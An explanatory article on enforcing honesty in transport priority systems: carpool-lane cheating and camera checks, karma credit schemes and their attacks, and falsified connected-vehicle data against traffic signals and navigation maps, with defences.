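The 91 takes the opposite approach, with a small penalty and a camera that photographs every car in the carpool lane. A wrongly accused driver loses the toll and $5, rather than $500. But such a small penalty won't deter cheats if the camera misses many of them. At a $23 toll, a driver with a 70% chance of getting caught still saves money on average by lying. Police can also issue citations of about $500, but only to the few drivers they stop.

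### A model of drivers who misreport their class

These calculations assume a fixed chance of getting caught. In practice, operators inspect more when cheating is common, and drivers cheat less when inspections are common. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations*, by Wu, Jin and colleagues, models both responses together.

In the model, each car sends a radio message stating its class to a roadside unit, which admits the car to priority or ordinary lanes. Drivers know their own class, but the operator knows only what share of drivers belongs to each class. An ordinary driver who sends a false message pays for the technology to fake it and risks a fine, but may get a faster trip. The operator can pay to inspect any car. Inspection always reveals the car's true class, and the operator keeps any fine.

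Ordinary drivers never all lie, because the priority lanes would then be slower than the ordinary ones. If faking a message costs more than the time it could save, nobody lies and the operator doesn't inspect. If it costs a little less, a few drivers lie, but too few for inspections to pay. When faking is cheaper still, and the fine is large, the operator inspects some cars at random. Two conditions then have to hold:

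share of liars in the priority lanes = inspection cost / fine

value of time saved by lying = cost of faking + chance of inspection × fine

If more drivers lied than the first condition allows, the operator would profit by inspecting every car, and if fewer lied, it would inspect none. Under the second condition, ordinary drivers do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth.

In a worked example, 2,400 cars arrive per hour and 30% of them belong in the priority lanes. An inspection costs $5, the fine is $100 and faking a message costs 50 cents. The share of liars in the priority lanes is then 5%, or 38 cars alongside 720 honest ones. Lying saves about 81 cents' worth of time, so the operator has to inspect only 0.31% of priority cars. (Wu and colleagues print 0.34%, and say that 2.15% of ordinary drivers lie, where their formula gives 2.26%.)

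Doubling the fine would roughly halve the number of liars but not eliminate them, since an operator that never found a lie would stop inspecting. Cheaper inspections have a similar effect. Lying stops completely only when faking is expensive, and Wu and colleagues point out that even an expensive device costs little per trip if a driver uses it every day. A toll-tag switch costs nothing to misuse, so these lanes have to rely on inspection.

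The operator in the model cares only about its inspection costs and its income from fines. In San Mateo County, the income from carpool citations goes to the state, not the county, so an operator with only these concerns would never pay for an inspection. One that also counted the delays to honest drivers would inspect even when the fines didn't cover the cost. The model also assumes a fixed number of priority drivers, which leaves out people who pay at first and start cheating when they see others get away with it.

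The example also doesn't show much harm. The 38 liars delay each priority car by about 0.15 seconds, while the average time in the ordinary lanes drops from three minutes to one, because those lanes had been almost full. Lying improves traffic in the example only because the operator has reserved far too much road for priority cars, but on the 91 and the 110, the express lanes themselves were congested.

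### Patrols, cameras, apps and smaller discounts

**Patrol officers** can look into a stopped car, so they should make few mistakes about who is in it, but they can stop only a tiny share of cars. Stops beside fast traffic are also dangerous for officers, and KSL reports that Utah's troopers have to weigh enforcement against the risk of crashes caused by sudden lane changes.

Cameras can check every car, but early ones didn't work. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Automated Vehicle Occupancy Verification*, Chan, Bu and colleagues (2011) independently tested a roadside infrared camera in California, using cars with known numbers of occupants. They found that the camera was very inaccurate and judged the system unready for use. One persistent problem was that parts of the car or other passengers blocked the camera's view of some occupants.

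The 91's system, which went live in August 2025, photographs the front and back seats from the median. RCTC planned to lower a barrier wall from 59 to 42 inches so that the cameras could see in. Software flags cars that seem to have fewer than three people, and a person checks the photos before the account is charged. The system has caught drivers using mannequins and hats on headrests, according to CBS News' *Riverside County installs cameras to catch carpool lane violators on 91 Freeway*, but those catches don't show how many decoys got through.

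RCTC says few drivers dispute the charges once they learn there are photos. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some honest drivers won't notice a $5 fee or bother to contest it. To measure errors, an auditor would have to send cars with known numbers of passengers, including sleeping children and babies in rear-facing seats, through the lane and record how often the system counts too few or too many people.

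The human check becomes more important as cheating falls. Suppose 400 of 1,000 carpool claims are false, and the software flags 90% of false claims and 2% of true ones. It flags 360 false claims and 12 true ones, so 3% of its flags are wrong. If the number of false claims falls to 50 and the 600 true claims remain, it flags 45 false claims and the same 12 true ones, so 21% of its flags are wrong.

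*91 Freeway Drivers See Toll Relief After Camera Crackdown* (2026), from the AI-assisted news digest Hoodline, quotes an RCTC official who said tolls had fallen for everyone else as cheats left. The model of a congested lane predicts this, but he gave no figures, and tolls also change with traffic and the season. Comparing the share of carpool claims that were false before and after the crackdown would better measure whether drivers have stopped cheating. The more than $1 million recovered in tolls and fees doesn't show that they have, since successful deterrence would reduce that income.

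The budget also gives RCTC a mixed incentive. Staff estimated that false claims cost $3 million a year in tolls but expected the cameras to bring in $4 million a year after costs. Recovering the lost tolls alone wouldn't produce that much, so the forecast presumably relies on many drivers continuing to cheat and pay the fee.

Cameras take some privacy from honest carpoolers, because they photograph the inside of every car in the lane to find those with too few people. RCTC's design removes faces from the photos, and an official told KNX News that nobody had complained (*Cameras on the 91 Express Lanes now peek inside your car*). The photos still record how many people travelled in a particular car and when. Chan and colleagues reported in 2011 that Utah and Minnesota banned the use of cameras to enforce carpool rules. Minnesota is now considering cameras, but a consultant warned in a February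 2026 report of high costs, legal obstacles and objections over privacy.

**Apps** ask drivers or passengers to confirm a carpool by phone. The Bay Area was working on a pilot by 2022, according to a discussion hosted by the urban policy group SPUR (2022). San Bernardino County preferred to test cameras, arguing that apps still depend on drivers' honesty. A lone driver could fool an app that counted phones by carrying three, just as one person can fool a site that counts accounts by opening several. The app would also miss children who don't have phones. The county's four-month camera trial, approved in April 2026, compares several companies' systems without penalising anyone, so staff can find errors before they lead to penalties.

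**Reducing the discount** makes lying less profitable without inspecting anyone. RCTC considered charging carpools half the toll in the morning. At the top toll of $23, a lie would then save $11.50, so officers would need to catch 2.3% of lies, instead of 4.6%, for a $500 fine to deter lying. But the 2,160 honest carpools in the morning table would have to pay half the toll, while the 1,430 false ones would still get half off. Some honest carpoolers might go back to driving alone, which would put more cars on the road.

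Martin Wachs, an urban planning professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that congestion pricing in its purest form charges every vehicle. Charging everyone would remove the need to count passengers, but also the reward for sharing a car. In Minnesota, carpools and vanpools are half of the vehicles in the express lanes and carry 64% of the people. An operator that keeps the reward for carpooling has to check who qualifies. A marked carpool lane like the 91's makes this easier, because only about a quarter of the vehicles use it and they all pass the same cameras.

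## Designing priority rules under which honest claims pay

A camera can show how many people are in a car, but not whether the driver is late for an operation. When nobody can check a claim, the priority rule itself has to make people better off telling the truth than lying.

Suppose a priority lane has room for 20 of 100 waiting drivers, and 10 of the 100 have urgent trips. If only those 10 say "urgent", they all get in. But any driver can say it without a fee or penalty, and saying it can only improve their chances, so all 100 will say it. The operator then has to pick 20 at random, and on average only two of the urgent drivers get in.

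*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980. The theorem covers one-off decisions without payments and with at least three possible outcomes. If honesty is always each person's best strategy, and the rule never passes up an outcome that would help somebody and hurt nobody, the rule has to work like a lottery that draws a name, gives that person her favourite outcome, and draws again to settle anything she doesn't care about. An operator can do better only by charging for priority or by linking today's decision to later ones.

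### Charging money

In 2013, Carlino, Boyles and Stone proposed auctions to decide which self-driving car goes first at an intersection. The auctions are second-price, meaning the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose going first is worth $3 to Ann and $2 to Bob. If both bid honestly, Ann goes first and pays $2. If Bob exaggerates and bids $4, he wins but pays $3 for something worth $2 to him.

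In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019), any car in a lane could bid to help the car at the front go first. This lets an urgent driver at the back speed up the queue, but it also weakens the incentive to bid honestly, since a driver who expects others in her lane to bid has a reason to bid less.

The main objection is that bids reflect income as well as urgency. A rich driver on an ordinary trip may pay $5 to save a few minutes, while a poor driver on an urgent one can afford only $3. The auction then gives priority to the less urgent trip, even though both drivers bid honestly.

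*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) simulated 9,000 commuters passing through a bottleneck with a fast lane and a slow lane. A fifth of the commuters had high incomes and valued their time six times as highly as the rest. Under the best possible toll, the high-income commuters filled the fast lane and never queued. The others queued for 37 minutes on average, the same as with no toll.

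Objections of this kind can delay a scheme for decades. The economist William Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan didn't start charging drivers until January 2025. The peak toll was $9, down from a planned $15.

### How karma works

*Karma* replaces money with credits that people earn by yielding and spend on priority, but can't buy or sell. Each driver can bid any part of their balance. The highest bidder gets priority and pays the bid, either to the driver who gave way or into a pot that the system shares among everyone. Winning therefore leaves a driver with fewer credits for later bids.

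Elokda, Censi and colleagues give a minimal example in which each driver gets one token, good for one trip in the priority lane on either of two days. The lane has room for half the drivers, and each trip has a 50% chance of being urgent. Suppose priority is worth 8 on an urgent trip and 2 on an ordinary one. A driver with an ordinary trip on the first day gains at most 2 by using her token. If she saves it, the worst case is that everyone else has saved theirs too. Even then, she has a 50% chance of getting into the lane on the second day, when priority is worth 5 on average, so the saved token is worth 2.5, more than she could gain by using it on the first day.

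A driver with an urgent trip on the first day should try to use her token, since 8 is more than she can expect from the second day. Honesty on the first day is best whatever the other drivers do if priority is worth more than three times as much on an urgent trip as on a non-urgent one. If the ratio is smaller, honesty is still best as long as the others are honest.

Bidding lets drivers show how much they want priority. Suppose Ann and Bob each start with 5 karma to bid with and meet at an intersection four times. Each time, the winner gives karma to the other driver. The harm to a driver of giving way is 10 if the trip is urgent and 1 if it isn't.

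| Round | Ann | Bob | Goes first | Ann's karma afterwards | Bob's karma afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent, bids 3 | Not urgent, bids 0 | Ann | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Not urgent, bids 0 | Urgent, bids 3 | Bob | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Urgent, bids 3 | Urgent, bids 4 | Bob | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | Urgent, bids 3 | Urgent, bids 1 | Ann | 6 | 4 |

Each driver loses 11 to delays, and the total of 22 is the lowest possible. If they tossed a coin each time, they would lose 31 on average.

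Now suppose Bob bids 4 in round 1 although he is in no hurry. He goes first and avoids a cost of 1, but has only 1 karma left. That is enough to win round 2, because Ann bids nothing, but he has no karma for round 3 and can only tie with Ann in round 4. His average cost rises from 11 to 15.

Karma is worthless after the last round, so both drivers should bid everything they have in round 4. The example leaves this out. The schemes described below avoid the problem by running indefinitely.

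### What the simulations found

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars that met in random pairs at intersections. Each car had a 50% chance of being urgent. A car that gave way received a penalty of 3 if it was urgent and 0 otherwise. The two cars' combined penalty averages 1.5 per meeting if a coin toss decides who goes first, and 0.75 if the urgent car always does.

When selfish cars valued each future meeting at 85% of the one before it, their equilibrium results were very close to those of a central controller that knew every car's urgency. Cars that cared only about the present bid everything they had whenever they were urgent. They did much worse, but still better than with a coin toss.

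*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) compares having the winner pay the loser directly with having the winner pay into a common pot that is then shared out. The choice makes little difference if people think far enough ahead. If they care only about the present and winners pay losers directly, one person ends up with all the karma, and contests among everyone else are decided at random. Sharing out the pot prevents this because people who have spent all their karma soon have some to bid again.

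They also added a group of people who were urgent more than 10% of the time, the rate for everyone else. The table shows how often this group won its contests, and how often it would have won under a controller that has everyone's true urgency and always serves the more urgent person.

| Group's share of the population | How often the group is urgent | Contests won with karma | Contests won with the controller |
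|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.2% | 60.0% |

These people were actually urgent, but a real controller would have to rely on what people say, so anyone could win 68% of contests by falsely claiming to be urgent half the time. With karma, being urgent more often doesn't win people more contests, so they have little to gain from pretending.

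In CARMA, commuters bid karma for a place in the fast lane during a 15-minute slot, and the karma collected each day is shared equally among everyone. When commuters were equally well-off and in a hurry a fifth of the time, the scheme cut average queuing by 20% and travel costs by 30%. The best possible toll did about equally well. But karma also worked for the mixed-income group, where rich and poor commuters both queued for about 30 minutes on average.

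In one variation, commuters who travelled early or late received up to four times as much karma as those who travelled in the middle of the rush hour. This reduced queuing by a further 36% compared with the toll. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that this variation would be harder to explain and run, and they haven't worked out the best way to share out the karma.

### Why a bid can be useful without being true

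In a second-price auction for money, an honest bid is the amount that priority is worth to the bidder. A karma bid has no equivalent amount, because karma is useful only for getting priority later, so how much to bid depends on the driver's balance, how urgent her next trips will be, and what others are likely to bid.

In Elokda and colleagues' simulations, people who were low on karma and expected their next trip to be urgent bid nothing on the current one. Someone making the same trip without such plans might have bid 2. Bids therefore depended on more than urgency, but people generally bid more when their trip was urgent. As a result, priority usually went to the person who needed it more, and the results came close to those of a controller who knew everyone's urgency.

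With karma, each person weighs a trip only against their own other trips. If all of Bob's trips mattered ten times as much to him, he would still rank them in the same order and have the same karma to spend, so his best bids wouldn't change. Neither a high income nor exaggeration therefore helps.

Giving everyone an equal share of karma also disadvantages people whose needs really are greater. A patient who travels to hospital every day gets no more priority than someone who is occasionally late for the cinema. Elokda and colleagues suggest giving people such as emergency carers a larger share, but the operator then has to check who qualifies, which is the same problem that carpool lanes have.

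### Attacks on karma

The most obvious weakness of a scheme that shares karma equally is that drivers can open extra accounts. Suppose 100 drivers have one account each, and 20 of them use the fast lane each day for 2 karma apiece. The system collects 40 karma a day and gives each account 0.4, enough to use the lane every fifth day. If one driver opens four more accounts, her five accounts together receive about 1.9 karma a day, so she can use the lane almost every day. Banning transfers between accounts doesn't stop her if she can bid from any account with enough karma. The operator would have to tie each account to something hard to duplicate, such as a registered vehicle.

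Research on *scrip systems*, where people earn credits by doing favours and spend them on favours from others, suggests giving new accounts no credits. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) points out that extra accounts then have to earn every credit by working. Extra accounts can still help their owner by raising the chance that one of them is chosen for work that earns credits. In a karma system, starting everyone at zero wouldn't be enough if every account also received a daily share.

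*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) finds that each additional account is worth much less than the one before, so even a modest cost per account may deter most people. But if many people open extra accounts, those who don't will find it harder to earn credits, which gives them a reason to open them too.

Extra accounts can also make a scrip system collapse. If there are too many credits, people feel rich enough to stop working for more, and the exchange of favours breaks down. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), an average of 9.5 credits per person works almost perfectly if everyone has one account, but the system collapses if a fifth of the users open a second. An operator who mistakes the extra accounts for new users and issues more credits makes a collapse more likely. Karma auctions should be less fragile, because bids can rise when karma is plentiful, but a scheme with fixed prices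 would have the same weakness.

**Collusion** can get around a ban on transfers. In the 2007 study, a group of users can lend each other credits through fake transactions. Two friends could do the same at an intersection where the winner's bid goes to the loser. If one bids 10 karma and the other bids nothing, the second friend receives 10 karma. People could also sell karma this way for cash, which would bring back the advantage of being rich. Such transfers become almost useless if winning bids go into a common pot that is shared equally. With 1,000 people sharing the pot, the friend gets only 0.01 karma. But equal shares also make extra accounts valuable, so the designer has to decide which attack is easier to prevent by other means.

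People can hoard karma without any bad intent. In one CARMA simulation, 2% of commuters wanted to travel just before the rush hour, when they could get through without bidding. They received karma every day and would eventually have held all of it. Withholding new karma from anyone who had more than 30, three times the average, solved the problem with almost no effect on traffic.

People who think further ahead than others build up larger karma balances and get somewhat more than their share of priority. Elokda and colleagues reduced this advantage with a tax of 0.005 × k² on a balance of k, so someone with 10 karma loses 0.5 and someone with 20 loses 2. However, the tax gives people another reason to open extra accounts, since splitting 20 karma between two accounts halves the tax. A cap on balances creates the same incentive.

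Learning agents can exploit predictable bids. If an honest car always bids 3 when its trip is urgent, a program that detects this can bid 4 to beat it and save its karma the rest of the time. The simulations don't test this kind of attack, because they assume everyone has already reached an equilibrium. Whether learning agents would reach one is an open question. A designer could test this with the learning attackers used on reputation scores, as long as the attackers can also open accounts and trade favours.

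### A guarantee that holds whatever others do

*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) works out the worst that can happen to an honest user if everyone else behaves badly, under a simpler scheme without redistribution. In each of T rounds, one person can use a shared resource, such as a computer cluster. A user with a fair share α starts with αT tokens, and all users' fair shares add up to 1. The highest bidder in each round wins and pays the bid in tokens. How much the user values the resource varies randomly from round to round, independently of earlier rounds and other users.

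Her *ideal utility*, v*, is the most she could expect to gain per round if she could have the resource in a fraction α of the rounds and chose the ones that mattered most to her. Lin and colleagues prove that she can follow a strategy that gives her an average expected gain per round of at least

(2 − √2 − O(√(log T / T))) × v*

whatever the other users do, even if they all work together against her. The first part, 2 − √2, is about 0.59. The O term is a correction that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

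Suppose a bidder's fair share of a resource is 10%, there are 1,000 rounds, and she needs the resource in about 100 of them. She has 100 tokens and the other bidders have 900 in total. If she always bids 1 when she needs the resource, she has enough tokens to win all 100 times, but the others can outbid her in almost 900 rounds. If she always bids 2, they can outbid her in fewer than 450 rounds, but she runs out of tokens after 50 wins. With any fixed bid, she can be sure of only about half her ideal utility. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer proved a guarantee of one half for this auction, and Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos later extended it to resources that someone needs for several rounds in a row.

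Lin and colleagues improve on this by making her bids unpredictable, so the others don't know how much they need to bid to beat her. Each time the resource's value to her is in the top 10%, she bids a random amount between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41), until she runs out of tokens. In the example, she can expect to get the resource about 59 of the 100 times she needs it, before the correction for the limited number of rounds.

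There isn't much room for improvement, because several people sometimes need the resource at once. No scheme can guarantee everyone more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the ideal. If ten users with equal shares all follow the random strategy, each gets about 65% of the ideal, the most any scheme could give all of them.

Because the proof treats all other users as a single opponent, it covers collusion and secret transfers among them, but not fake accounts that come with their own tokens. If one of 10 users opens 10 extra accounts and all 20 accounts get equal shares, an honest user's fair share falls from 10% to 5%. She is still guaranteed 59% of her ideal utility, but that ideal is now based on half as many rounds.

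The guarantee also doesn't carry over automatically to karma, where spent credits return to the users. Elokda and colleagues consider recirculation an advantage, because someone who bids badly or has an unlucky month can recover. Recirculation also lets the scheme run indefinitely, whereas a fixed supply of tokens has to last for a set number of rounds.

### Evidence from outside simulations

This research includes no road trial of karma. In 2022, Elokda and colleagues knew of only one real use of a karma-like scheme, in food banks, and the 2025 overview still described use on roads as a future goal.

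The food banks belong to Feeding America, a US network that distributes donated food. Each food bank has a balance of "shares" and uses them to bid for the donations it needs. At the end of each day, the network redistributes the shares winners spent, in proportion to the number of people each food bank serves. Food banks spend only a small part of their balance each day and save the rest for when other sources provide little food, which is how karma is supposed to work. The participants considered the system fair. But they are charities with staff who can learn the rules, and Feeding America knows who they are, so extra accounts are unlikely to be a problem.

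*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) tested karma in an online experiment that paired ordinary people at random and varied how urgently they needed a resource. Almost everyone did better than with random allocation, and few if any did worse. Participants didn't bid as the theory recommends, but karma still helped those whose bids were off by as much as three or four units on average.

A choice between bidding and not bidding worked at least as well as a full range of bids. This is encouraging for roads, where drivers can't stop to work out a bid at every intersection. Elokda and colleagues suggest that software could bid for them, but the experiment didn't test how people would do against software designed to exploit them.

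### Making it safe to disclose information

Some priority rules penalise people for telling the truth. In 2018, Sayin and co-authors designed an intersection for self-driving cars that avoids this by charging each car for its effect on others. Cars pay in "time tokens" instead of money. Censi and colleagues describe the design as a variant of the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, a general method for making honest reports the best strategy.

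Suppose two cars reach an intersection together, and waiting would cost the first car 5 tokens and the second car 2. The first car goes ahead and pays 2, the cost of the other car's delay. If the second car falsely claims that waiting would cost it 6, it goes ahead but pays 5 to avoid a delay that would have cost it only 2.

The same kind of charge can discourage false arrival times. A car that says it will arrive earlier than it can may get a slot it can't use, and it still has to pay for delaying the others. If it says it will arrive later than it can, it may miss a slot worth more than the charge. This works only if tokens are valuable to the cars and each car has enough of them.

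US airlines had a similar problem with *ground delay programmes*. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights at their departure airports and assigns each a later landing slot. Until the late 1990s, it based the slots on the latest information from the airlines. An airline that reported a cancellation early lost its claim to that flight's slot, so airlines had a reason not to report cancellations.

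Suppose four flights are due at about 10:00, but the airport can handle only one landing every ten minutes. The FAA would give Airline A the 10:00 and 10:20 slots, B the 10:10 slot, and C the 10:30 slot. Airline A knows that it will cancel its first flight. If it says so before the FAA assigns the slots, the other flights all move up and A's second flight lands at 10:10. If it waits until afterwards, it can move its second flight into its 10:00 slot and save another ten minutes. This leaves the 10:20 slot empty, and if A doesn't report that, the slot may go unused.

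In 1998 the FAA began to assign slots according to the original schedule, a rule called *ration by schedule*. Airline A now keeps its claim to both slots even if it reports the cancellation immediately. It can move its second flight to 10:00, and C's flight can take the empty slot at 10:20. If an airline has no flight that can use an early slot, a second rule, called *compression*, gives that slot to another airline and gives the first airline a later one it can use. Reporting a cancellation can therefore help an airline's remaining flights.

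An airline's claim to slots depends on a schedule published before anyone knew what the weather would be, so no one has to judge whether the airline is being honest. It could still try to gain slots by scheduling flights it doesn't intend to operate, but it would have to do so well in advance and then disappoint the passengers who had booked them.

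## Protecting traffic signals and maps from false vehicle data

Nobody has a schedule of the cars that will reach an intersection in the next two minutes, so a traffic signal that responds to live traffic has to rely on roadside sensors or on data the cars send about themselves.

A *connected vehicle* broadcasts its position, speed and heading about ten times a second, usually over a range of around 300 metres. A computer at the intersection divides each car's distance from the stop line by its speed to estimate when it will arrive. It then searches for the signal timing that minimises the cars' total delay.

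Each message therefore acts as a request for green time, even though the driver hasn't asked for it. A single car approaching an empty turning lane can be enough to trigger a green light for that lane. If the message is false and there is no car, other drivers wait unnecessarily.

False vehicle messages can cause long delays, but they can't make a signal give conflicting directions a green light at the same time. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, point out that separate hardware prevents this and also enforces minimum and maximum green times.

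### One false car among a hundred

The US Department of Transportation sponsored the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which was tested at intersections in Arizona and California. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) was the first detailed security analysis of I-SIG. In its attack model, a single vehicle, perhaps parked at a nearby gas station, sends properly signed messages that give a false position and speed.

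The researchers simulated medium traffic at a typical intersection and took 873 snapshots, most with about 100 vehicles. For each snapshot, they tried every false arrival the system would accept and calculated how much longer the real cars would wait. When all cars were connected and I-SIG had its default settings, the most harmful false message increased total delay by 68.1% on average.

According to the project's own documents, I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6% when the data are true. An intersection with 100 hours of delay would then have 73.4 hours with I-SIG. One car sending false data would raise that by 68.1%, to 123.4 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that a single such car could make delay 23.4% worse than if the city had never installed the system. The 26.6% and 68.1% figures come from different tests, so the result is only a rough estimate.

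The 68.1% is also an upper limit, because trying every possible message takes much longer than a real attacker would have. But an attacker with only a few seconds to choose did almost as well. Total delay rose by 66.7% over a simulated hour at a real intersection, with traffic counts the researchers took from video.

### Why one late arrival could hold up everyone

Suppose a light is about to change and one more car is 20 seconds away. Keeping the light green for it would make 30 cars on the other street wait 20 seconds each, or 600 seconds in total. The controller should let the light change, because the late car would then wait perhaps 60 seconds for the next green.

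I-SIG's method could make that comparison if it planned far enough ahead. But it had to finish each plan within about five to seven seconds on slow roadside computers, so the developers limited it to two planning stages. This gave each direction only one green, and a car that missed it had no later one in the plan. The program also picked the plans that left the fewest cars unserved before it compared delays, so it would hold a green for one late car even if that delayed many others.

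With honest data, this shortcut added only 6.5% to total delay compared with planning five stages, so ordinary testing did little to reveal the problem. Planning five stages would have reduced the harm from the worst false message from 68.1% to 11.5%, as long as nearly all cars were connected.

When fewer than 95% of cars were connected, I-SIG estimated where the others were. It took the farthest stopped connected car in a lane as the end of the queue and assumed that unconnected cars filled the space ahead, so one false report could make it count a whole queue of cars that didn't exist.

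The table shows how much one false vehicle increased total delay in the hour-long simulations. Chen and colleagues used late arrivals against two-stage planning and false queues against five-stage planning, except when all cars were connected and the signal system did not have to estimate a queue.

| Cars that are connected | Two stages (default) | Five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
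| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

When the controller planned further ahead, it could postpone some cars to a later green, and repeated false messages could then postpone the same cars again. Left-turn queues grew until they blocked the lanes going straight. On one approach, about 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. Rerunning only the late-arrival attack with the setting changed to five stages would not have revealed this problem.

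These attacks are sabotage. A selfish driver might fake a queue just to get a longer green light, but the study didn't measure how much time that would save.

### An attacker who doesn't know the rule

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of I-SIG's code, but Huang and colleagues tested one who could see only the cars' messages and the resulting signal times, which are both broadcast openly. The attacker used 30 hours of simulated traffic to train a simple substitute model to predict how long each light would stay green.

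The substitute was accurate. When it ran the signals with honest data, total delay was only 1.5% higher than with I-SIG. An attacker who used the substitute to choose false vehicles increased delay by 19% when adding one at a time and by 23% when adding up to ten at a time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in a later version with the same title, explain why nine extra vehicles made so little difference. The single vehicle had a false arrival time, which exploited I-SIG's weakness in handling late arrivals, while the group only made a lane look busier.

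The 19% increase is much smaller than the 67% in the earlier study, but not knowing the code may explain only part of the gap. The two studies used different simulators and traffic levels. The attacker with the substitute model also chose the message that would change the signal times most, which isn't always the one that causes the most delay.

As with reputation scores, keeping the rule secret offers limited protection when outsiders can watch the results. Huang and colleagues suggest adding random changes to the signal times to mislead anyone trying to learn the rule. But honest drivers would get slightly worse timing every day, even if nobody ever attacked.

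### What happened to I-SIG

Tampa was one of three places chosen for a federal trial of connected vehicles. *Keeping the Green Wave Going* (Frey and Novosad, 2019) reports that more than 5,000 people volunteered, but the project equipped only about 1,100 cars, and an average of 536 of them travelled regularly in the study area. That was too few to measure traffic queues, so the team used roadside cameras and radar to estimate where the queues ended.

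The Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority switched off I-SIG and planned to look into a newer version used in Madison, Wisconsin. Its *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3 Comprehensive Transition Plan (CTP)* (2021) reports that I-SIG needed more than 90% of cars to be connected to work well, and that signal controllers got stuck between phases and had to be restarted. None of the problems the plan lists involved an attack.

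The radio standard that I-SIG used is also being phased out. The Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for its replacement, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), in November 2024, according to ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025). RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* describes a two-year timeline for ending use of the old standard. In September 2025, the trade publication RF Globalnet reported that carmakers were still cautious about installing V2X technology.

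Much of the current work involves public and commercial fleets. Utah has equipped 215 buses and snowplows, according to the Utah Department of Transportation's *Connecting the West Program*. Maricopa County, Arizona, plans to equip about 400 transit, emergency and freight vehicles, according to Highways News' *Cohda Wireless supports connected vehicle initiative in Arizona*. In July and August 2026, project teams in Texas and Utah demonstrated traffic signals that give priority to emergency vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*.

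Fleets are easier to protect than private cars, because an agency knows who owns each vehicle and can inspect its equipment. But an ambulance's request affects a traffic signal far more than an ordinary car's position does, so a stolen or misused ambulance device could do more harm.

### Misusing emergency priority

Long before connected vehicles, many US cities fitted traffic signals with receivers that gave a green light to any vehicle with the right flashing infrared emitter. Imitation emitters then went on sale to ordinary motorists. In 2005 Congress made it a federal crime to sell one to an unauthorised user or to use one without authorisation. The maximum prison sentence was one year for selling and six months for use. Manufacturers also added identification codes so that receivers could ignore unknown emitters and record the others.

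A code or digital signature can show that a request came from a fire engine, but not that the fire engine is on its way to a fire. Tampa's bus priority system checked whether a bus needed priority. Buses requested it automatically, but the roadside unit would extend the green light only if the bus was behind schedule. A city could similarly check emergency requests against its dispatch records.

The check shouldn't hold up a real emergency. Suppose wrongly granting priority makes 60 cars wait 20 seconds each, while wrongly refusing it delays an ambulance by 40 seconds. If the city considers a second of ambulance delay as bad as 1,000 seconds of ordinary delay, it should grant any request with more than about a 3% chance of being genuine. It makes more sense to grant the request, then check the records and penalise misuse.

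### False traffic jams on maps

Navigation apps estimate traffic speeds from their users' phones. If many phones on a street move slowly, the app reports a jam and sends other drivers elsewhere. Someone who wants a quiet street or a clear road therefore has a reason to fake a jam.

Huang and colleagues cite work from 2013 and 2014 on using virtual traffic jams to influence the routes suggested by apps such as Google Maps and Waze. In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along streets in Berlin, and Google Maps showed the streets as congested. This required no false location or speed data, because Google Maps treated the phones as cars.

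Using the median speed instead of the average wouldn't help here because, as with ratings, the median fails once false reports outnumber honest ones. Counting phones that stay close together as one vehicle would help, and would also stop a crowded bus from looking like a traffic jam. It wouldn't stop a Sybil attack in which someone invents separate phones at different points along the street.

A falsely reported jam can also keep away the drivers whose phones would have shown that the street was clear, just as an early false complaint can drive away buyers who would have rated the seller. An app could keep sending a few drivers down the street to check, but when the jam is real, those drivers get stuck in it. Data from road sensors, where they exist, would avoid this problem.

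### What signatures and sensors can catch

All three federal trials used a central system that issued digital credentials to vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2025). The signature on a message lets a receiver confirm that the message came from an approved device and has not been altered. This makes it harder for outsiders to fake vehicles. But the attackers in both I-SIG studies had valid credentials, so their false messages would have passed this check. A car's owner has ample time to tamper with its equipment unobserved, and a device that receives a false position will sign it like any other.

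To check whether a message is true, the intersection needs evidence the sender doesn't control. Chen and colleagues suggest reusing the detectors buried at many stop lines, or adding cameras. But traffic cameras typically cover about 100 metres and the messages travel 300 or more, so an attacker can report a false car beyond the cameras' view.

In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues designed a detector that extends the check to more distant cars. It first compares the cars that the sensors can see with what those cars report, then uses a standard model of how drivers follow each other to estimate where cars further away should be. The bigger the gap between a car's estimated and reported positions, the more suspicious the detector rates it. Finally, it recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious cars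 to see whether any of them was causing much delay. This helps protect an honest car with a poor GPS signal, because removing it will often change the delay very little.

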